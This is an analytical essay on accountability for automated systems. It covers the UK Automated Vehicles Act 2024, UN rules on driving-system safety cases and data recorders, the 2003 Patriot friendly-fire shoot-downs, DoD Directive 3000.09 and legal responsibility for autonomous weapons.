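A car needs government authorisation before it counts as self-driving in Britain. To get it, the car must be able to travel safely and legally while nobody controls it or watches the road ready to step in. The government must judge safety by a published statement of principles, which must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. Neither the Tesla in the Benavides case nor the Uber test car in Tempe would qualify, because their drivers had to watch the road. The Act would therefore not have given immunity to those drivers, George McGee and Rafaela Vasquez.

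Every authorised car must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, probably its maker or the developer of its software. This company has general responsibility for keeping the car up to the standard. It must be of good repute, financially sound and competent to do the job. A public register lists it, so anyone can find out which company is responsible for a particular car.

The *user-in-charge* is a person in the car who could take the controls but is not using them while the car drives itself. PACTS's *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024) lists this person's remaining duties as keeping the car roadworthy and maintained, and resuming control when prompted. In other respects the law still treats the user-in-charge as the driver. The user-in-charge's legal immunity does not cover a driver's condition or qualifications, so it does not protect someone who is drunk. It also does not cover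 unpaid tolls, or the use of the system outside its approved conditions by someone who has tampered with the car.

When a journey has no user-in-charge, such as when a robotaxi drives empty, a licensed *no-user-in-charge operator* must detect problems and respond to them. The self-driving entity remains responsible for how the car drives. Anyone who runs a vehicle with neither a driver nor a licensed operator commits an offence, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone.

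### One journey

Suppose a man is reading a novel while his authorised car drives on the motorway. The car misses a sign at roadworks and does 65 mph in a 50 mph zone. A mile later it can no longer detect the lane markings, so it issues what the Act calls a "transition demand", telling him to take over within ten seconds. The Act sets no fixed time limit, but the user must have long enough to prepare and take control. The car then hits a barrier and injures a road worker. Who is responsible depends on the order of events.

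| What happens | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|
| The car speeds before it asks him to take over. | The company |
| The car hits the barrier during the ten seconds, while still driving itself. | The company |
| He takes over after four seconds and drives carefully, but the car's earlier speed makes him hit the barrier two seconds later. | The company |
| He takes over and drives carelessly into the barrier. | The man |
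| He ignores the demand. After ten seconds the car drives on into the barrier, although its authorisation requires it to deal safely with a user who does not respond. | The company |
| He ignores the demand. The car copes as its authorisation requires, but a crash still follows from his failure to take over. | The man, if his conduct amounts to an offence |

The Act treats the speeding as a "traffic infraction", and the company is not convicted of speeding. A traffic infraction is something that would be an offence if a person had been in control, assuming that nothing could be proved about that person's state of mind. The government can then fine the company, or order it to prevent similar infractions or compensate other road users. Later regulations will set the maximum fine and may tie it to turnover. A single infraction is also enough for the government to suspend the car's authorisation,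 which may cost a company much more than a fine, as the Cruise case showed.

The road worker does not have to wait for any of this. The law firm CMS writes in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* that insurers will cover civil liability to other road users under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018.

The handover is the riskiest moment for the man, both legally and physically. His immunity generally ends with the ten seconds, even if he is still reading his book. The car must therefore give a demand that any lawful user can perceive, including users with disabilities, and another alert when the time runs out. If prosecutors charge him, he must prove that he was the user-in-charge and that the ten seconds had not ended. If he argues instead that the car failed to deal safely with his failure to respond, he needs only enough evidence to raise the point, and prosecutors must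 then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. For either defence, he needs a record of what the car did and when.

### What the company must tell the regulator

The government can order a company to hand over information or to produce someone for interview. The order can cover anyone who has done paid work for the company, even if that person has no other connection with Britain. This helps when the engineers who understand a car's software work abroad.

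A company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety information, or withholds safety information it has a duty to provide. Information counts as safety information if it would change a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. Cruise's report to NHTSA, which left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian, would probably have met that definition.

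Prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone meant to mislead. To defend itself, the company would have to show that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Cruise's law firm blamed poor coordination rather than intent, but under the British rule, poor coordination would suggest that the company had not met that standard.

The maximum sentence for an individual is five years in prison, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. A company that concealed one dragging would not face the heavier offence for the injuries in that crash, because the crash came before the concealment. The company could face the heavier offence if another of its cars later dragged someone in the same way.

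Regulations may also require each company to nominate a person, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the information it provides. If the company commits an information offence, so does the nominee, unless they took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. The court must ignore the company's due-diligence defence when it considers the nominee's guilt, so it could in theory convict the nominee over a report for which it acquits the company.

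Whether this person becomes a moral crumple zone depends on what the job allows them to know and do. At Cruise, a paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the crash report. If a company nominated someone in his position, prosecutors would have an easy target and the regulator would get no better information. A nominee who can question engineers, see the raw data and refuse to sign would have the knowledge and authority that the tracing condition requires.

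These duties are mainly to the government. A false statement to journalists, such as Cruise's claim that its car had stopped at once, is not an information offence under the Act. The public gets the register and an annual report on how automated vehicles perform. Officials who disclose a company's information without authority commit an offence. The Act does not require anyone to publish individual crash reports, whereas NHTSA publishes them every month.

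### Inspectors and advertisements

The Act also creates inspectors to investigate the causes of incidents without deciding who was to blame. They can search premises, seize equipment and demand information. They can also require the police to let them interview a witness first, including someone the police suspect of a crime. Their reports cannot give an opinion on blame, but can include findings from which readers could infer it.

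The British inspectors do similar work to the NTSB but are less independent, because they are civil servants and the minister who authorises the cars also appoints them. US law bars the use of NTSB reports in civil suits, but the Act has no equivalent yet and leaves later regulations to decide whether courts can use the inspectors' reports. Until those regulations are made, an engineer cannot know whether a frank answer to an inspector will be used in court.

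The Act's limits on marketing address the problem raised by the name "Autopilot". The government may reserve certain words or symbols for authorised vehicles. Even without a reserved word, a business commits an offence if its promotion is likely to confuse British road users about whether an unauthorised vehicle can safely and legally drive itself. Prosecutors do not have to find a driver who believed the claim. In the Benavides case Tesla could object that McGee had never heard Elon Musk's statements, but that objection would not be a defence under the Act. A business can commit these offences from anywhere in the world, and an individual faces up to two years in prison.

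### Not yet in force

Most of this system does not operate yet. The official text of *Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Part 1*, which covers authorisation, operators and the information offences, is labelled "Prospective", meaning it is not in force. Carrilho's summary, updated in September 2026, gives 2027 as the government's target for full implementation. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement of safety principles before the government can authorise any vehicle. Much of the detail, including the maximum fines and the exact duties of operators, depends on regulations.

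### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's 2021 law requires a driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", who must be a natural person, whereas Britain's licensed operator can be a company. The German supervisor works from outside the vehicle and need not watch it continuously, but must be able to switch off the driving function and to approve a manoeuvre when the vehicle cannot continue by itself.

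The German rule makes it easier to name a person after an accident, but that person may not have had real control. The supervisor did not design the software and often learns of a problem only when the vehicle requests help. In San Francisco, a supervisor could have kept the Cruise car from moving off with the woman underneath if the car had requested help first, but it would not have done so because its software never detected that she was there. A supervisor responsible for many vehicles could end up in the same position as the hospital employee with twelve linen carts on her screen.

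Still, a person who can stop a vehicle is useful, and the British Act does not rule one out. An operator might well employ people to do much the same work as in Germany. The main difference is that Germany writes the human role into law, while Britain makes the company responsible for the outcome and leaves most staffing decisions to licence rules and the company's judgement.

### Two UN regulations with much the same content

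On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two parallel texts because countries check new vehicles differently.

 

UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It suits places like the EU, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

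By early December 2026, neither the Automated Vehicles Act nor the UN rules had changed what a carmaker must do. The notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July gives them six months to object to Regulation 185, which will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The UN News article *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an expected date that was too early, about a month after publication.

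The Global Technical Regulation has no direct force in any country. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of it. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not write the text into its regulations, though the UN regulation may influence what American regulators ask for.

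Both texts require a manufacturer to run a safety management system and have it audited. The system is a set of procedures that covers a vehicle from design to the end of its use. The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles on the road, report safety problems to the authorities and fit a data recorder.

The central document is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A manufacturer might claim, for example, that its car can cope with children who run out from behind parked vans. It would support the claim with simulations, test-track trials and driving on real roads, and would have to show that the simulations were realistic enough to rely on. If reports from the road later contradicted the claim, the manufacturer would have to revise its account of the hazard.

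A safety case suits software that meets more situations than a fixed list of tests can cover. It also leaves a record of what the company believed about its car before an accident, and accountability depends on such records. Japan's representative told the World Forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The weakness of a safety case is that somebody has to judge its argument, and an authority without enough experts may find it hard to refuse a long, confidently written document.

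Manufacturers have their own objections to the vagueness. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the American car industry, supported adoption but complained that nobody can yet measure whether a car drives as well as "a competent and careful human driver". It also objected to the rule that the system's driving must not cause collisions, because sensors can be obscured and cars need distance to stop. It would prefer to test whether the risk is unreasonable, which would be fairer to manufacturers but hardly more precise.

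### What the recorder stores

The recorder is officially called the data storage system for automated driving. The working group that developed it moved its guidance into annexes of the two regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the negotiating papers. The table draws on that guidance and on later papers.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What does it record throughout a journey? | Time-stamped events, such as switching the system on or off, leaving the conditions it was designed for, and falling back to a safer state |
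| What does it record around a trigger? | A continuous series of data on the vehicle's motion and sensors, with camera images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after |
| What is a trigger? | A collision, for example |
| How long does it keep the data? | Several months for the continuous series, on the assumption that manufacturers made in a May 2026 paper |
| Who can read it? | People with lawful access, through an interface that follows a public standard. The car's own display shows when the system was switched on or off, but data protection rules may restrict the exact times. |

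The first two rows are based on GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, and the rules on access come from its *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Sidley adds that manufacturers must supply the data in standard formats, with the information needed to interpret them. The family of Naibel Benavides Leon had to rely on a hacker for usable data.

Seven seconds of recording would have covered the Tempe crash from the first detection of Elaine Herzberg to the impact, but images alone would not have shown how the software's classifications changed. Storing data for several months helps only if someone copies it in time, and in the Benavides case it took the plaintiffs about five years to get the car's computers.

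GlobalAutoRegs reports that governments agreed during earlier work that the recorder's main purposes were to monitor safety and to identify when the system was in control, and that liability was a possible use but not the primary goal. In practice, these purposes are hard to separate from liability. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, points out that a record of handovers helps to determine who had operational responsibility at the time of an incident. Such a record could decide whether the man with the novel has a defence.

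### Disputes over recording and reporting

Governments and manufacturers disagreed most about what should trigger a recording. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a trigger based on time to collision, the time left before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course. Such a trigger could capture near misses as well as crashes. At about the same time OICA and CLEPA, the trade associations for carmakers and parts suppliers, submitted their own amendments to the recorder rules and a position paper on the Commission's idea, both listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. By March 2026 the working group was leaving near misses for a second phase of work. The delay matters because a near miss can reveal the same fault as a crash before anyone is hurt.

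The associations made a stronger case about lorries and buses. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), they argued that sudden braking is too sensitive a trigger for data that the vehicle must store for months, and that a vehicle's last stop is an unreliable sign of a crash. Records of hard stops at traffic lights would not help an investigator much. They proposed using a detected collision, together with the airbag system or a new independent trigger.

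Regulators and the industry had a related argument about the ordinary event data recorder, which cars carry whether or not they drive themselves. Regulators wanted ten readings a second to help them reconstruct accidents, while the industry objected to the burden and favoured two. The working group chose ten, which at 60 mph gives a reading about every 9 feet instead of every 44.

American manufacturers were more worried about what they would have to report. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned that a threshold of "medical attention" could cover someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and that companies would have to report the same crash under both the new rules and NHTSA's Standing General Order. Both complaints are reasonable. Its objection to reporting every crash in which a vehicle needs towing is weaker. A minor bump may disable a car by damaging a sensor, but the regulator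 can only tell minor bumps from serious faults if companies report both.

Some problems remain for the second phase, which begins in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and should produce draft amendments by January 2029. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan has raised the problem of "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. Investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident involving such a system, even with a perfect recording of what the car did. The log could lack the reasons that level 4 on the IEEE 7001 scales requires, because the software contains none in a form that anyone can read.

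Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want clearer handovers, in which warnings would become stronger if the user did not respond and the car would give up control gradually. If too little time remained for a safe handover, the car would have to fall back to a safer state instead of handing control to an unprepared user. This would also make the British rule fairer, since users should not lose immunity for failing at a handover that few people could manage.

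Some companies want authorities to approve driving systems separately from the cars that use them. This would avoid repeated assessments, but a British paper warns that it could leave legal responsibility unclear and lead companies to withhold information from each other. The Act's requirement of one self-driving entity per vehicle is a sensible answer, provided that the entity can get the information it needs from its suppliers.

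### If the company answers, does any person?

A fair criticism of company liability is that it may leave no person answerable for a death. Under the British Act, the personal offences for company staff concern information and advertising. An engineer who approves weak software but reports its weaknesses honestly commits none of these offences, and neither does the executive who set the deadline. Prosecutors could still use the general law, including manslaughter, but they would have to prove serious fault by a particular person when hundreds may have worked on the product. The company may treat a fine as a cost of business. Cruise paid its penalties, and prosecutors announced no charges against any individual.

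The argument for holding the company responsible is that it controls the design. Uber could fix its software and staffing, but convicting Vasquez changed neither. A British order to prevent further infractions can cover every car that runs the same software. It would also be unfair to punish the man reading the novel for the car's driving when the law did not require him to watch it.

That reply is convincing about where the main duty should lie. It does not show that individuals inside the company should be safe from consequences, because a company controls a design only through the people who make its decisions. The Act sets a stricter personal standard for how a company advertises its cars than for what it tells the regulator about their safety. A director commits an offence if a misleading advertisement results from the director's neglect. For misleading safety information, a senior manager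 who is not the nominated individual commits an offence only by consenting to it or conniving in it.

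## The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 and the US directive on autonomous weapons

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act will let an outside regulator demand a company's records and prosecute it for withholding them. Armed forces, by contrast, mostly investigate their own accidents and decide for themselves what to publish. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks missiles and aircraft by radar and fires missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and, eleven days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in all.

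Nine years later the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The shoot-downs are a good test of that policy because the Patriot system could already select and attack targets by itself. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names the two airmen killed by a Patriot crew late on 22 March 2003 as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. They were flying back to their base in Kuwait while the crew watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The crew's radar showed their aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at the crew, who fired in self-defence.

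A Royal Air Force board of inquiry reconstructed what had gone wrong. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises its findings.

1. Patriot's computer recognised missiles partly by how they flew. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered types from all over the world and not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado met the criteria when it began its descent.
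2. The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The Tornado did not answer the encrypted version, Mode 4. Its equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
3. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted version, Mode 1, but the battery did not have the codes loaded.
4. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they knew little about what else was in the air.
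5. They had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would probably have changed enough for the computer to reclassify it.

The Patriot crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. The Tornado's crew had also followed their procedures. The navigator checked the IFF switches at the right times, and ground staff had tested Mode 4 before the engines started. The airmen had a procedure for returning without IFF, but they could use it only if they knew that their IFF had failed.

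A human decided to fire this missile, but the decision depended on a judgement that the machine had already made. The same is true of the pilot in Sparrow's argument who approves a strike based on a computer's identification.

### The F/A-18

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest public account of the second accident. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years and led the laboratory's study of the shoot-downs.

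After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, Patriot units put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each launch. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a target and found Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18, which the missile destroyed.

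US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different explanation. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that two batteries and a command centre had each mistaken White's jet for a missile. As each reported a missile, the others became "increasingly confident", and the command centre then ordered the launch.

The two accounts suggest different remedies. Central Command's account implies that Patriot needed to get better at telling aircraft from missiles. That would not have helped if Hawley was right that the operators were looking at a false track rather than White's aircraft. In both accounts, extra human involvement did not prevent the error. The standby rule gave the tactical director a decision whose effect he misunderstood, and the three crews treated one another's mistakes as confirmation.

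### Why trusting the system was a mistake in Iraq

Patriot did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Eight of those engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile.

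With so many friendly flights, even a very accurate system produces a high proportion of false alarms. A system that mistakes one flight in 20,000 for a missile will make about two such mistakes over 41,000 flights. If it also detects all nine real missiles, two of its eleven alarms, or 18 per cent, will be false. Hawley's count of the real engagements is similar, with two friendly aircraft among eleven. An operator could therefore be wrong to fire on every alarm, even though Patriot almost never mistook an aircraft for a missile.

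In a heavy missile attack, most alarms would be real, and a crew that stopped to check each one might be overwhelmed. The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation, and the training of crews to trust it, suited that kind of attack but were a poor match for Iraq.

Hawley traces the mismatch to the 1970s. Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is crowded and objects are harder to identify. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. But crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came to rely on it. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the dangers, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. After the shoot-downs,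 a senior technical investigator told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". This is Hawley's own account of his foresight, but the board independently agreed that operators had learned to trust the software too much for the conditions.

The board and Hawley differ more on the remedy. The board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley thinks this would help little unless operators were much more expert, because people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails. He writes that with a badly trained crew, an automated system is in effect fully automatic. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. But by 2017 it had not made the training much longer, and similar errors still occurred in tests of new software.

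### What the inquiries revealed

The British board had the Tornado's accident data recorder, its wreckage, and witness statements from both countries. It praised the US Army for sharing information openly. From this evidence, the board ruled out that the navigator had switched off the IFF and identified the criteria that had led Patriot's computer to misidentify the aircraft, but it still had to infer the power failure. The Defense Science Board wrote of the incidents in general that there was often "insufficient data" to establish exact causes.

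The public learned less. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and its public summary gives the shoot-downs one page. Central Command took 20 months to release its summary on the F/A-18 shoot-down, and that summary did not explain how operators had mistaken a jet for a much faster missile.

The two countries also gave different accounts of why the Tornado was shot down. In May 2004 Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's IFF, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot, and Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The American story may have been accurate in every statement, but it left out most of the causes, so someone who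 read only that story would have thought that a fault in the British aircraft explained the deaths.

Some of the secrecy is justified. An enemy who knew exactly how Patriot recognises a missile could try to disguise one. The British ministry also withheld further details about the dead airmen at their families' request. Neither reason explains why the public could not learn who had approved such broad criteria, or who had sent a battery to war before its communications equipment arrived.

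Military investigators can publish much more than this. In December 2025 the US Navy released a 152-page investigation into the cruiser USS Gettysburg's shoot-down of an American F/A-18 a year earlier. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the investigators described rushed training and failed equipment as well as the crew's mistakes. By contrast, New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* describes a case in which most outsiders suspected that a Kuwaiti Patriot had fired, while anonymous officials blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. Without official records, outsiders could not tell whether to examine a largely automatic system or a pilot.

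### Nobody was punished

Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and it charged and disciplined nobody. The outcome of the F/A-18 case is less clear. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director, on the grounds that the director could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and a product of hindsight. But in December 2004, a Central Command spokeswoman told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. A senior officer may have rejected the board's recommendation, but this is unclear from the public accounts. White's father, an Air Force veteran, said that he did not hold the "young men" responsible.

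The Patriot crews therefore did not become a moral crumple zone, whereas Rafaela Vasquez arguably did in Tempe. They had less control than she did, and they had followed their training. The Army did face a consequence as an organisation, because after the second shoot-down the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Similar limits remained in 2017.

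But the people who set the criteria, shortened the training and chose automatic mode never had to explain themselves in public. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of four military cases including the Patriot shoot-downs, argues that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. In another case, the destroyer USS McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

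### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision, told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change" and did not ban any particular weapon.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected. A system with both modes, such as Patriot, falls under the rules for autonomous weapons.

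The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design must leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". An autonomous weapon by definition does not need a person to approve every shot, so commanders may exercise their judgement earlier, when they decide where, when and against what to use it. This flexibility makes sense because a crew facing dozens of missiles has no time to approve each interception, but it also makes the rule hard to enforce. Hawley says that an older requirement for "positive human control" over systems like Patriot was never clearly defined, and that in his experience people claimed to meet it by having "a warm body" at the controls.

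The other requirements are more specific. Testing must be realistic, and the technology must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Those personnel include trained operators and engineers, and probably investigators, but the directive does not guarantee the public or victims any information. People who authorise, direct or operate a weapon must use appropriate care and obey the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. Under the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, they remain responsible for their use of AI.

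Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well this review process works. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a 2019 report for Congress that identified no weapon that had gone through the review. In 2023, a Pentagon official declined to tell the group whether any had since.

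### Applying the directive to 2003

The directive did not exist in 2003, but its clauses can be compared with what the inquiries found.

| Clause | Requirement | The Patriot cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2.a | Appropriate human judgement | Doubtful. The Tornado crew chose to fire, but with about a minute and little information besides the computer's. The tactical director gave an order that he did not know, or had forgotten, would launch a missile. |
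| 1.2.a(1) | Realistic testing, and engagements that match commanders' intentions | Not met. Exercises had already shown that Mode 4 IFF performed badly, and tests had produced similar errors. |
| 1.2.a(2)(c) | Technology that relevant staff can audit and explain | Partly met. Investigators identified the faulty criteria in the Tornado case, but accounts of the F/A-18 still conflict. |
| 1.2.a(3) | An interface that makes clear which actions belong to the operator and which to the system | Probably not met for the F/A-18, since "ready" meant "prepare" to the tactical director and "fire" to the system. |
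| 1.2.b | Appropriate care by those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon | Met by the Tornado crew, according to Central Command. Disputed for the tactical director. |
| 2.9.b(8) | Training in the system's limits under realistic conditions | Not met. Crews learned to trust the system and had little practice with false alarms. |

On paper, then, the directive deals with most of what went wrong. Its weakness is in who checks. Clause 1.2.d(2) exempts some defensive weapons from senior review, and Patriot looks very much like the kind of weapon its drafters had in mind. To qualify, a system must meet several conditions:

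- **Operators supervise it and can stop an engagement in time.** Patriot's operators can halt a launch or abort a missile in flight, although in 2003 they did neither.
- **It attacks materiel, meaning equipment and not people.** Missiles qualify. A jet with a crew is a harder case, but the exemption depends on the intended use, and in Iraq Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft.
- **It defends against attacks that are urgent or come in large numbers.** Ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles clearly count.
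- **It provides local defence for installations or platforms with people in them.** A battery protecting itself or a base in Kuwait would probably qualify. The battery in the F/A-18 case was also defending a military unit near the front, and troops in the field are not an installation in the ordinary sense.

So the directive would probably have exempted the first battery's system from senior review, while the second's exemption is debatable. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements for testing, training, interfaces and legal review, and officials must document why a weapon qualifies. But in a senior review, the three officials must verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets". Anyone checking this for Patriot in early 2003 would have had good reason to examine the classification criteria and the thousands of friendly flights.

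The case for the exemption is that these weapons protect people from attacks too fast for human decisions, and that their targets are objects. This is a persuasive reason to have such weapons but a weaker reason to skip the review, since the Patriot cases show that a weapon meant to target only missiles can still kill people.

### The dispute with Anthropic and the order to rewrite the directive

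In 2026 the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, publicly disagreed over limits on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it deploy their models for "any lawful use". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using them in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the US. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in February and March the Pentagon responded with "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

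The disagreement was partly about who should set the limits. Unlike a supplier, an elected government answers to voters for how it fights, and a supplier whose permission the military depends on could withdraw it in a crisis. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit where the law has few restrictions. Directive 3000.09 does not ban fully autonomous weapons, and the executive can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

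On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that, under National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The memorandum also requires agencies to stop vendors from disabling critical systems without federal approval, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Commanders at every level remain "personally accountable", but in the journal's summary this refers to duties not to censor speech, embed ideological bias or enable unauthorised surveillance, and does not clearly cover a weapon that hits the wrong target.

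Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a quick revision would endanger American and allied troops, and asked the Pentagon how it would reduce the risks if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement (Gallego, 2026). His concern is well founded, since both Patriot shoot-downs killed friendly airmen after inadequate testing and training.

The revision was due by early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported. By early December 2026 the Pentagon did not appear to have published one, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to its policy. Meanwhile it is expanding its use of these systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes plans for a new command devoted to autonomous warfare. (The next section covers the parallel UN talks on human control.)

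### Why criminal law may not reach a machine's error

Killing an ally by mistake is not normally a war crime, so the Patriot cases did not raise the question of criminal guilt under international law. That question might have arisen if a battery in automatic mode had instead classified an airliner as a missile and shot it down.

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, a war crime ordinarily requires intent and knowledge. The crew meant to destroy a missile and did not know that civilians were in danger. The machine selected the airliner but cannot form criminal intent, so the commander is the remaining person who might be held criminally responsible.

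The doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes by their forces that they failed to prevent or punish. It fits this case badly because, if neither the crew nor the machine has committed a crime, the commander has no crime to answer for. Even if a court overcame that problem, it would have to decide what the commander knew. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) discusses the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia's 2004 appeal judgment in the case of Tihomir Blaškić. The judges rejected negligence as a basis for liability. They required that a commander have information that put him on notice of offences, and held that knowing about "any kind of risk, however low" was not enough.

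The Rome Statute is stricter on military commanders, because it also covers those who "should have known". But a machine that acts within seconds may give them no warning of a particular error. Until the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot commander knew at most that the system sometimes made mistakes. The shoot-down showed him that it had mistaken a jet for a missile. That knowledge would strengthen a charge of carelessness over a second accident, but he would still have known only of a malfunction, not of a crime.

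This is the legal version of the responsibility gap, though other kinds of law narrow it. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a person or a machine did it. Malik and colleagues cite the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who proposes "war torts" that would make states liable for harm by autonomous weapons without convicting an individual. Military discipline can also punish negligence without proof of intent. The Patriot inquiries had that option but did not use it against anyone.

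### Judging the decision to deploy

Commanders can be at fault for how they chose to use a machine even if they are blameless for a particular error it makes. Before using it, they can find out what it was tested for, what else will be in the air and whether the crew can recognise a mistake. If something goes wrong, a record of the answers can be checked afterwards.

In 2003 this approach would have moved attention from what the crew did in one minute to decisions the Army had made over a decade. The Army had Hawley's warning, poor IFF results from exercises and reports of near misses in 1991. It also had a good reason to use automatic mode, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage every step of an interception. An inquiry might well have found the choice of automatic mode reasonable but the broad criteria, thin training and missing communications equipment unreasonable.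 It might also have struggled to attribute those failures to individuals, since many officials contributed to each, but those officials could at least have been required to explain themselves.

Malik and colleagues propose that part of this explanation should go to legislatures. Within 72 hours of authorising certain autonomous operations, a government would have to notify a parliamentary committee with access to classified information. The government would confirm that it had identified who was responsible and assessed proportionality, and would state the range of targets and the foreseeable harm to others. The committee could question the reviewing officials in private and then publish a redacted summary. The questioning matters because officials can easily produce a written assurance but would find it harder to maintain a false account under follow-up questions.

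The proposal would not have covered Patriot. It applies to offensive cyber operations that could affect civilian infrastructure, and it excludes purely defensive tools to avoid discouraging their use. This exclusion has the same weakness as the directive's exemption, but there is a practical reason for it, since a committee could not usefully examine every air-defence battery.

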